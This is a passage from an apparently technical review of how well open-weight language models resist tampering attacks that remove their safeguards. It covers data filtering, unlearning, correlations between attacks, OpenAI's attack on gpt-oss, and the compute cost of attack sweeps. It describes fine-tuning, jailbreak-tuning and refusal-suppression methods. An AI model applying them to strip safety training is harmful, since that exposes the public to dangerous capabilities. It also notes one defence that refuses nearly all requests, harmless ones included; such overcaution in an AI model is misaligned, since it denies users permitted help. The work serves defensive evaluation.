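The entries are in words because the paper plots accuracy during the attacks without printing the values. It also sets no accuracy threshold for counting a model as broken, which has led to conflicting accounts of the result. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the 10,000 steps as the training needed to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues describe them as training that the models resisted. Both descriptions could fit a model that regains its knowledge slowly and gets close to the unfiltered model's score near the end of the attack.

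The attack was long, but O'Brien and colleagues tried few variations of it. All four runs used the same learning rate, and the plots show the mean and standard deviation across runs, not the most successful run. In a side experiment, they found that a learning-rate warmup made attacks slightly more effective, and that it took a longer warmup to break TAR reliably. They acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more.

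### Why step counts don't compare

O'Brien and colleagues support their claim of a record with a table of the largest attacks in earlier papers. The rows below include the attacks on TAR by Tamirisa's and Qi's groups, and three tests of methods for removing knowledge, by Zora Che and colleagues (2025), Jakub Łucki and colleagues (2024), and Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024). The last column is the product of the two before it.

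| Paper | Most distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Examples seen, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues (2024) | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

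The attack on the filtered models ran for 20 times as many steps as the longest attack by Tamirisa and colleagues, but it showed the model only 2.5 times as many examples, counting repeats, and about 1.5 times as many distinct examples. Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but showed the model less than a twentieth as many examples, counting repeats. The counts that include repeats are steps multiplied by batch size, and they are upper limits because a paper's longest run and largest batch may come from different experiments.

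Examples also vary in length. O'Brien and colleagues used about 1,900 tokens per example. In their 3,375-step attacks, Zloczower and colleagues trained each model on 27,000 pairs of short requests and answers. That is about a third as many steps and a sixth as many examples as in the attack on the filtered models. If a pair averaged 200 tokens, which is only a guess, each model saw 5.4 million tokens, less than a fiftieth as many as in the attack on the filtered models.

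Converting everything to tokens still wouldn't make the results comparable, because a model learns more from a token of text on the tested subject than from a token of unrelated text, and learning rates differ between papers. The table also lists the most steps each group tried, not the number needed to break a defence. Tamirisa and colleagues ran attacks of up to 500 steps, some of which TAR survived, while Qi and colleagues ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps, some of which broke it. The best evidence for filtering is therefore the side-by-side test against Circuit Breakers, which used the same architecture, data and attack, rather than the 10,000-step figure.

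### Missing knowledge and suppressed behaviour

A defence added after pretraining usually leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to make it accessible again. A little training on almost any data may do that. Ten examples were enough in the 2023 attack by Qi and colleagues. But if a filtered model has never read about a particular virus, training it to answer questions in general will not supply the facts, and the attacker has to teach them.

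Qi and colleagues had proposed testing for this difference by fine-tuning the model on unrelated data and seeing whether the knowledge returns, a test that TAR failed. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, Circuit Breakers quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biosecurity questions did not change. This result is the clearest sign that filtering gives a different kind of durability, and it depends much less on the choice of stopping point.

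Fine-tuning on harmless data can still partly undo the effect of filtering, however. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They then fine-tuned a filtered model with 3 billion parameters on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. What the model learned carried over to viruses, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The same training helped the unfiltered model even more, so the filtered model remained behind.

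If the attacker has to teach the model new knowledge, the supply of suitable text matters as much as the number of fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, but they expect good data to be harder to get. They point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the cost of the text alone, because it includes the cost of writing the test questions and the documents were published papers. Truly dangerous material may be much harder to find, though Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant protein data is already public.

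### How much training restores the knowledge

Later studies agree that filtering works, but their estimates of how much fine-tuning is needed to undo it differ enormously. They usually measure the training a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered model's prediction loss on the removed subject.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without its biology articles. It needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up, or 92 million if they had also removed neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. A model that had learned biology and then undergone RMU, a standard unlearning method, needed 13 million. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text and found filtering ten times as robust to fine-tuning as an unlearning method. The 7,000-fold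 slowdown they also report applies to their largest model before any attack, when its medical loss matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medical documents but got a very different number. Their model, with about a billion parameters, caught up after only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers. Penalising the model during pretraining for predicting medical text well raised this to 2.09 million, still only 0.01% of the pretraining tokens.

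The gap between 85 million and 0.10 million tokens is too large for model size to explain. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest against each model. They trained on educational web text and measured the loss on research papers, so a model could probably improve quickly by learning how papers are written, before it had learned much medicine. Prediction loss can therefore recover much sooner than the ability to answer questions, and neither token count shows how much fine-tuning the models of O'Brien and colleagues would withstand.

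Maiwald and colleagues are the most sceptical about durability. Their largest filtered protein model recovered fully for $47 to $79 of computing time, although the cost rose with model size. They estimate that one run of the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models costs about $50, if the attacker already has the data. That is a small barrier compared with the cost of earlier attacks on refusals. Filtering does hold up better than post-training defences, but those fail almost at once.

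Filtering also depends on finding nearly all the unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues used English and Spanish stories to test whether they could keep a model from learning Spanish. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter. The term list of O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of relevant documents in a mixed test set, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. Making a filter stricter therefore removes more useful text, while loosening it lets the model learn more of the unwanted knowledge.

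### Supplying the answer in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. A model connected to a search tool could find such passages itself, though the researchers point out that a person could use the same tool directly.

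Circuit Breakers helped here because they interfere with the model's use of biological text even when the prompt contains the answer. Data filtering and Circuit Breakers cover different weaknesses, and using both also worked better against some attacks that involve no training. But fine-tuning removed this protection too, and no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false biology, rather than only leaving them ignorant of the subject. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised scores on the biosecurity questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

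They list other limits. The models are small, handle only text, and are weaker than others of their size. The tests use multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons and do not measure whether a model could help someone make one.

### Why this doesn't protect refusals

None of these fine-tuning results measure refusal. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their main models as chat assistants, and a low WMDP score meant the model didn't know the answers. The 10,000 steps therefore don't show how long a model would keep refusing requests it could answer.

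O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can durably block precise knowledge but not tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Specific facts about a virus come from a small set of documents that a filter can remove, but willingness to help does not. A model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a fraudulent one, and a developer can't remove that ability by deleting documents about fraud.

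They tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2025), one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps of harmful fine-tuning, versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant than versions of the unfiltered one. The filtered models were also easier to manipulate with example answers in the prompt. The result fits the explanation, but two small models are weak evidence for a general rule.

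A developer can both filter the pretraining data and train the model to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. If an attacker fine-tuned the refusals away, the model would try to answer but would know less about the subject. Removing the refusals would be enough for the attack to succeed on requests that need no special knowledge.

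## Whether fine-tuning scores predict resistance to other attacks

An attacker who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, search for a prompt that gets past its safeguards, or alter its internal activations while it runs. Most durability scores come from fine-tuning alone, so they are informative about the other attacks only if models that resist fine-tuning also tend to resist those. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this by running 11 attacks on each of 74 models. They found that fine-tuning usually did at least as much damage as the best prompt attack, and that the success of several kinds of tampering with weights or activations correlated with the success of prompt attacks.

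### Eleven attacks on 74 models

All the models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sixty-five were trained to unlearn biology related to weapons. Che and colleagues produced 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods and saving eight checkpoints from each training run, and the other was the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. The remaining nine were existing chat models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with any request.

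Five of the attacks change only the prompt. The other six alter the model itself. Two disturb its activations, one deletes its least important weights (pruning), one fine-tunes it on harmless text with LoRA, and two fine-tune it on text chosen to bring back the suppressed behaviour, one using LoRA and the other updating all weights. An attack's success is the rise it causes in WMDP biosecurity accuracy or, for the chat models, in the StrongREJECT score. Each prompt had to work on all questions, so that a rise would reflect the model's knowledge rather than a trick that forces a particular answer.

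Che and colleagues also needed to keep ruined models from distorting the results. They gave each unlearned model $M'$ a score that compares it with the original model $M$:

$$S(M') = \frac{[W(M)-W(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{W(M)-W_{\text{chance}}}.$$

$W$ is WMDP accuracy and $U$ is a weighted average of three general tests, with half the weight on a test of written answers. The original model scores 0, and a model scores 1 if it does no better than chance on WMDP and keeps all of its general performance. The correlations gave more weight to models with higher scores. The table shows the best checkpoint for each method, with WMDP accuracy in per cent.

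| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Circuit Breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
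| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning quickly undid the unlearning. One attack, a single gradient step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning attacks ran for at most 16 steps, although their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. Only TAR largely resisted, and again the resistant model could hardly write. It scored 0.12 on the test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

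### How well one attack predicts another

Across the 65 unlearned models, success rates for different prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97. A model vulnerable to one prompt attack was usually vulnerable to the others, so adding a second prompt attack to a test suite provides little new information. Correlations involving tampering attacks were more varied and generally weaker. Full-parameter fine-tuning runs with different settings often produced different results, and results from LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning were less similar to each other than results from prompt and activation attacks were.

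In their main text, Che and colleagues name pruning, harmless fine-tuning and the two attacks on activations as tampering attacks whose success predicted that of prompt attacks. They do not name malicious fine-tuning there, although it is the source of most durability scores. A figure caption includes fine-tuning among the correlated attacks but does not specify which kind. The six usable models in the table (all except GradDiff and TAR) rank differently under the best tampering attack than under the best prompt attack. Circuit Breakers ranked first against prompt attacks and fifth against tampering, while RMU ranked fourth against prompt attacks and first against tampering. The rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.2, which with only six models is no evidence of a relation in either direction.

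Che and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the worst result from any prompt attack, based on the results of a few attacks. They fitted the regression on seven unlearning methods and tested it on the eighth, to imitate the arrival of a new kind of model. The best set of three prompt attacks explained 77% of the variation, and the best set of three that could include tampering attacks explained 82%. The five most accurate sets of three each contained at least one tampering attack and at least one prompt attack, and three of them contained malicious LoRA fine-tuning.

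These predictions are too rough to choose between close candidates. The best trio had a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points, assuming the paper's value of 0.0453 is a fraction, even though its column is labelled as a percentage. The best prompt attack in the table raised accuracy by between 1 and 14 points, so a 4.5-point error could easily reverse the order of two close candidates. These trios were also the best of at least 165, which makes them look somewhat better than they would on new models.

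### Three dimensions and a small suite

If robustness had a simple enough structure, a developer could run a few attacks and work out the results of the rest. Che and colleagues looked for such a structure with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the results vary most. Write $A_{ij}$ for the success of attack $j$ on model $i$, and $m_j$ for that attack's average success. A three-dimensional structure means that

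$$A_{ij} \approx m_j + z_{i1}v_{1j} + z_{i2}v_{2j} + z_{i3}v_{3j}.$$

Three numbers $z$ then describe each model, and three numbers $v$ describe how strongly each attack's result depends on them. Once $m$ and $v$ are known from earlier models, three attacks on a new model give three equations for its three values of $z$, and the formula then predicts the results of the other eight attacks. The three attacks have to differ in kind, because similar attacks would give nearly the same equation.

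Three components explained 89% of the variation for the unlearned models and 96% for the chat models. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on these results, Casper (2025) takes the 89% figure as evidence that different attacks exploit related mechanisms in the model.

These results give some support for using a small suite of attacks, but both percentages overstate how well three components approximate the full results. The analysis, as Che and colleagues describe it, centres the results without rescaling them, so an attack whose effect has four times the standard deviation across models contributes sixteen times as much to the total variance. Fine-tuning changed accuracy far more than prompts did, so three components could capture most of the total variance and still miss much of how models differ under a prompt attack. The chat models also provide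 only nine rows of data, which can vary in at most eight independent directions after centring, so three components were bound to explain much of the variance.

The first component for the unlearned models mainly separates the two malicious fine-tuning attacks from all the others. A suite of three fine-tuning attacks could therefore measure that component three times and reveal little about the other two. One LoRA attack, one full-parameter attack and one prompt attack would probably be a better use of three runs. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers still don't generally understand which attack configurations a stress test needs and which are redundant.

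### Where the prediction fails

The evidence is weakest for refusals. Among the nine chat models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between resistance to tampering and resistance to their five prompt attacks. This could mean that there is no correlation or that nine models are too few to show it. In the same models, they did find a correlation between resistance to tampering and resistance to Cascade, a proprietary attack that spreads its request over several turns of conversation.

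Attacks were also less predictive when the task changed. Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's own test of biological knowledge had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on WMDP. Che and colleagues removed the part of the institute's scores that WMDP accuracy predicted, then tested whether the success of attacks on WMDP could predict the rest. Except for pruning and harmless fine-tuning, the attacks predicted it only weakly. A durability ranking measured on one kind of harm may therefore not hold for another.

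The 65 unlearned models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because most are successive checkpoints of the same eight training runs. All of them started from one Llama model, so we can't tell whether the three components would look the same in another model family.

### Defences built against fine-tuning

Most of the methods that Che and colleagues tested were not designed to resist fine-tuning. For defences that were, fine-tuning scores may be especially poor predictors of resistance to other attacks, because training improves their resistance to fine-tuning directly. Two papers from 2026 support this. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that such defences remain brittle under attacks that use fewer resources and involve no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that attacks of this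 kind raised harmful-response rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

A suite made only of fine-tuning attacks can therefore rank the wrong candidate first. Kuo and colleagues also compared several defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including their own defence, ART, which they designed against a training-free attack. These are the percentages of BeaverTails prompts on which each attack succeeded.

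| Model | Fine-tuning | Training-free attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0 | 67.0 |

TAR does much better than ART in the fine-tuning column, where ART appears to have no effect, but ART does better than TAR by 18 points in the other column. Each defence does best against the kind of attack it was trained on, so a test suite with only one kind of attack favours the defence trained on that kind. The combined model does well in both columns, but a developer with only the fine-tuning results would have had no reason to try it, since ART alone had shown no benefit.

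The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues also withstood long fine-tuning but not a different attack, since they still answered well when the prompt contained the necessary passage. Casper and colleagues point out that no existing safeguard against supplying such passages in the prompt survives tampering.

Some evaluators have begun to test models with more than fine-tuning attacks. The toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues also runs a test that requires no training, and TamperBench includes an embedding attack. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) goes much further, calling for worst-case analysis to cover every kind of change a user could make to a model, including merging it with another model and compressing it. It says that current safeguards typically fail across this range of changes.

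### Fine-tuning as a conservative bound

There is a good argument for relying on fine-tuning anyway. Kuo and colleagues themselves call it the most expressive class of attack. Full-parameter fine-tuning can in principle move the weights anywhere, including to the weights that any other edit would produce, and a model can learn to behave as though a successful prompt were always present. If $T$ is the set of models that some other attack can produce and $F$ the set that fine-tuning can produce, then

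$$T \subseteq F \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\theta \in T} H(\theta) \le \max_{\theta \in F} H(\theta).$$

On this view, no other attack can make a model more harmful than fine-tuning does, so a developer who gets harmfulness after fine-tuning low enough can stop worrying about the other attacks.

The experiments by Che and colleagues mostly agree. The better of their two malicious fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 unlearned models. To make the test harder, team members from the UK AI Security Institute contributed an attack hidden from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning also did better on eight of the nine chat models, and the exception already complied with everything. Casper argues that fine-tuning is at least as good as any other way of bringing out a harmful capability the model has.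 Resistance to short fine-tuning attacks could then support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) for models whose weights stay private. For open-weight models, he claims only that a resistant model is probably no worse than the alternatives already available.

But the inequality compares the worst models in each set, and a suite finds only the models that a few fine-tuning runs reach, on particular data and with a limited number of steps. In the comparison by Kuo and colleagues, the training-free attack did more damage than fine-tuning even to the undefended model (99.0% to 76.6%), which should be impossible if the fine-tuning score were a true upper limit. The comparison may be uneven, because in their main experiments a training-free attack counted as successful on a prompt if any of up to 96 settings worked, and a single fine-tuned model has no such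 advantage. The tampering attacks also did not tend to exceed Cascade, which is further evidence against the bound.

The bound is most believable when the evaluator has searched hard for the best fine-tuning attack, using both LoRA and full-parameter training, and when the harm depends on something the model already has. If a defence works by making training unstable, the fine-tuning score may be low only because training failed, so the bound is least believable in that case. Only 17 of the 65 unlearned models came from RepNoise and TAR, the methods meant to resist fine-tuning. Most of the 64 successes were therefore against other methods, which makes them weaker evidence about defences of this kind.

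The bound can also fail when a suite excludes attacks that make the model much less useful. Dombrowski and colleagues found that their training-free method preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than fine-tuning did. A suite may therefore exclude its most harmful fine-tuning run but still count a training-free attack.

Even a valid bound can be too loose to be useful. After tampering, the six usable unlearned models scored between 57% and 71% on WMDP, close to the original model's 70%, but no prompt attack raised any of them above 39%. This gap hardly matters to someone releasing open weights, because attackers can fine-tune the model, which makes the score after tampering the relevant one. RMU would then be the right choice of the six. A company that offers only a chat service without fine-tuning is concerned with prompt attacks, and Circuit Breakers resisted those better, scoring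 28% compared with RMU's 34%.

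## The compute cost of attacking every candidate

A developer who wants to choose between candidates has to run the whole attack suite on each of them. With $N_c$ candidates, $N_a$ attacks, $N_t$ trials per attack and $N_s$ seeds per trial, the cost is

$$\text{cost} = N_c\,N_a\,N_t\,N_s\,(c_{\text{train}} + c_{\text{eval}}),$$

where $c_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of one fine-tuning run and $c_{\text{eval}}$ the cost of testing the model it produces.

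A sweep of nine attacks with 40 trials each, the nominal size of TamperBench, takes 360 runs for one model, 7,560 for 21 models and 36,000 for 100. Running every trial with five seeds would raise the last figure to 180,000. Repeating only the most harmful configuration of each attack takes less compute. Four extra seeds for each of the nine configurations add 36 runs per model, a tenth of the sweep, and show how much of the highest scores is due to chance. This approach misses configurations that failed in their only run but would have worked with another seed.

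TamperBench's sweep was slightly smaller than this because Hossain and colleagues ran the embedding attack only once per model, for a total of 321 runs per model and 6,741 across 21 models. Forty trials of that attack, each using as much compute as seven or eight fine-tuning runs, would have nearly doubled the sweep's compute. They ran far fewer trials on the larger models, with 30 trials of one attack on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 30 trials of each of two attacks on Qwen3-32B. These smaller searches were enough because the attacks succeeded, but if they had failed, the results would have been weak evidence of durability.

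### One run in operations and minutes

Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Zloczower and colleagues give a total in GPU-hours. Zloczower's team explain that their recorded training times leave out some of the work of generating answers, judging them and building the defences. They do report running 96 attacks, including 12 extra runs on other undefended models, for a total of 324,000 training steps and 2,016 tested checkpoints.

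Those counts allow a rough estimate for one run on a model with 8 billion parameters. The attack shows the model 27,000 examples, counting repeats, or 5.4 million tokens if they again average 200 each. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, carrying the error back through the layers takes two more, and computing how to change the weights takes another two. LoRA skips most of the last part because the original weights are frozen, so the total for a LoRA run is about

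$$4 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (5.4 \times 10^6) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. Full-parameter training needs about $2.6 \times 10^{17}$. As a check, the estimate by Qi and colleagues for their 1,000-step attacks on TAR, scaled down to 27,000 examples, is $3.7 \times 10^{17}$.

Testing adds to the compute cost. Zloczower and colleagues tested 21 checkpoints. For each one, they generated 1,000 answers of up to 512 tokens, ran a judge with about 2 billion parameters, and asked 600 multiple-choice questions. The times below are for one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that can in principle do about $10^{15}$ operations per second. The assumed speed is 40% of that, except when generating answers, where it is 10,000 tokens per second.

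| Part of the run | Tokens | Operations | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA training | 5.4 million | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 7 |
| Generating 21,000 answers of 512 tokens | 10.8 million | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 18 |
| Judging the answers | 10.8 million | $0.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 2 |
| 12,600 multiple-choice questions of 150 tokens | 1.9 million | $0.3 \times 10^{17}$ | 1 |

Generation takes as many operations as training but more than twice as long, because a model writes its answers one token at a time and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory at each step. The difference depends on the assumed lengths of the answers and training examples. If the answers averaged 250 tokens, generating them would take about 9 minutes, and if every training example ran to 512 tokens, training would take 18. In either case, testing at 21 checkpoints takes about as long as the attack or longer, while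 a single test at the end adds only about a minute.

Hardware matters at least as much. *(A)iSpy* (2026), a paper on trojans in machine learning infrastructure, reports 2.00 seconds per training step for a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 6000 Ada workstation GPU. At that speed, 3,375 steps would take almost two hours, although the paper's batches and examples may differ in size from those assumed above.

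The sweep totals below are based on 8 minutes for a run tested once and 28 minutes for a run tested at 21 checkpoints.

| Candidates | Runs | GPU-hours, one test per run | GPU-hours, 21 tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 48 | 168 |
| 21 | 7,560 | 1,008 | 3,528 |
| 100 | 36,000 | 4,800 | 16,800 |

The largest figure is a little more than the 15,600 GPU-hours that O'Brien and colleagues needed to pretrain one of their models. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for prompt classification, reports a cost of $88.60 for 109 hours on rented RTX 4090s, or 81 cents an hour. An H100 costs more, and at an assumed $2.50 an hour, the sweep of 100 candidates would cost between $12,000 and $42,000. For models with 70 billion parameters, it would cost about nine times as much.

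These totals leave out runs that crash or have to be repeated. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a large sweep of a different kind, in which the runs behind the results took 1,929.8 GPU-hours and failed, cancelled or overwritten runs took another 448.5. A developer should probably allow about a quarter more GPU-hours for such runs.

### One costly attack on one model

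Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI put a great deal of effort into attacking that one model rather than sweeping many candidates. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack, which assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. This adversary could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The paper doesn't report how much OpenAI spent. At $2.50 an hour, $1 million buys 400,000 GPU-hours, about 24 times the higher estimate for sweeping 100 candidates.

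The attack used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results rather than training it to copy example answers. One stage rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. With only mild tuning of the settings, refusals fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its general ability. In the other stages, the team tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on specialist biology questions with access to a web browser, and on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

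Wallace and colleagues compared the attacked gpt-oss with o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High" risk. OpenAI's safety policy defines "High" as the level at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In OpenAI's biology tests, the attacked gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one benchmark and lower on the rest. It was usually the best of the open-weight models, but on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unattacked gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, the extra training produced a small gain on professional-level puzzles, which could have been due to chance. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

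Much of the gain in biology came from browsing and from the model no longer refusing. Neither helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the test tasks, and even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time and got useful help from it only 4% of the time. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and ways of choosing among several attempts, but none added more than four percentage points.

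Outside reviewers had limited time. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made 17 recommendations on the method, which OpenAI had limited to changes it could make in 14 business days with data it could obtain. OpenAI's model card lists which recommendations it adopted and which it did not. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools were simple, so a better attack might have achieved more.

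The team says the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The argument for release was that the attacked model added little to what was already available, so it did not depend on the refusals surviving the attack. The study is therefore useful for deciding whether to release a model, but it does not rank safety-training recipes. Repeating it on ten candidates would take ten times the compute. The team lacked the capacity to attack even the rival open models in the same way, and they note that this understates what malicious users could do with those models. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

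### Cheaper attacks and borrowed settings

A developer with many candidates has to reduce compute somewhere, and the simplest way is to use only LoRA. By the estimate above, LoRA cuts training operations by a third and memory use by more. It also seems to weaken the attack only slightly. In the later version of TamperBench, average harmfulness was 0.82 after harmful full-parameter training and 0.81 after harmful LoRA training. A LoRA attack, the jailbreak-tuning method that gives the model an excuse for answering, scored highest on 14 of the 21 models.

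However, these averages come mostly from undefended models, and a defence can stop one type of training without stopping the other. A developer could reasonably screen candidates with LoRA, but should still test the likely winner with both types of training.

Searching for attack settings once, on an undefended model, and reusing them on every candidate saves far more compute. Hossain and colleagues did this when tuning the settings of two defences. They ran 40 trials of a weakened attack on the undefended model, kept the strongest configuration, and used it to score 30 versions of each defence. That takes 70 attack runs for one defence on one model, whereas a new 40-trial search for each version would have taken 1,200. They then searched for attacks again on the version they chose.

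That last search matters because a setting that works on an undefended model may be wrong for a defended one. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, a ten-step attack broke the undefended Llama model, but breaking TAR took 66 steps. A developer who reused the ten-step attack would have recorded TAR as unbroken. Reusing settings also favours defences that make ordinary training unstable, which an attacker may be able to overcome just by starting training more slowly. A compromise is to reuse several quite different configurations and run a few new trials for each candidate.

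### Stopping early

Stopping an attack once it has succeeded can save a lot of compute without changing which candidate wins, whereas stopping it because it hasn't succeeded yet may change the result. Suppose one candidate has finished its full sweep with a worst-case harmfulness of 0.45. If a second candidate reaches 0.60 on its third run, and the attacked model meets the utility constraint, the developer can drop the second candidate because a worst-case score never falls as more runs come in. It makes sense to start with the attack that is usually strongest. This rule doesn't work for a mean, which later runs can lower. If the margin is narrow, the decisive run is worth repeating.

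Stopping an attack before it has worked is riskier. *HARC* (2026) introduces a defence of that name and reports a fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B, with a test every 20 steps. HARC failed within about 160 harmful examples, roughly as fast as ordinary safety training, while Circuit Breakers partly resisted the attack until about 400. A screen that stopped at 160 examples would have correctly rejected HARC but overstated the durability of Circuit Breakers. A third defence, RepBend, never failed, but only because the model refused nearly everything, including harmless requests. Checking whether a candidate answers ordinary questions would have caught this before any attack.

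The early part of a long run is a poor substitute for a short attack, because the learning rate may still be warming up. A developer who wants to screen candidates with 300-step attacks should use a learning rate schedule designed for that length.

Stopping a run early may save less time than expected, because most of the tests happen near the start. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, 18 of the 21 checkpoints fall within the first pass over the data. Stopping after that pass would save two thirds of the training but only a seventh of the testing, so by the estimates above a run would take about 20 minutes instead of 28. Skipping the ten checkpoints in the first 48 steps would save more time but would miss a very quick failure.

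### Smaller stand-ins

Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so testing a recipe on a model with 1 billion parameters takes about an eighth as much compute as testing it on one with 8 billion. Sometimes a developer has to test on a smaller model because the larger one is too big for the available tools and hardware. The toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight H100s. For Llama-3.1-405B, the researchers had to write separate code and fine-tune a compressed version of the model.

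Their results also show that a small stand-in can understate the danger of an attack and overstate the damage it does to the model. Across the Llama 3 family, accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it, so the safety gap grew with size. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Under a utility constraint, an attack might therefore fail on the stand-in because that model loses too much capability, but still succeed on the full-sized model.

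An error that affected every candidate equally would not change their ranking. But the best recipe on the small model may not be the best on the large one, since defences behave differently even on models of the same size. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models with 8 billion parameters, it reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two. VAA protected Zephyr but not Llama-3.1. A small model therefore seems useful for finding bugs and ruling out hopeless recipes, but not for choosing between the good ones.

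### A cheap screen before the full sweep

A small attack can be enough to reject a candidate. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a new form of safety training by fine-tuning the model with LoRA on 400 conversations, using three seeds and 40 harmful test prompts. The fine-tuning removed the safe behavior even when all the conversations were harmless, so a larger sweep was very unlikely to reverse the rejection. But 40 prompts are too few to rank candidates that do survive, because the standard error is about eight percentage points if a model answers half of them.

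The training-free attack in the toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues, which suppresses a model's internal refusal signal, takes less computation than fine-tuning and can quickly expose a weak candidate. It would be unreliable for ranking candidates by their resistance to fine-tuning, since Kuo and colleagues found that TAR and ART ranked in opposite orders under the two kinds of attack.

These differences suggest a plan in two stages. The developer first runs each of the nine attacks once on all 100 candidates, then gives the five best candidates the full sweep:

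$$100 \times 9 + 5 \times 360 = 900 + 1{,}800 = 2{,}700 \text{ runs}.$$

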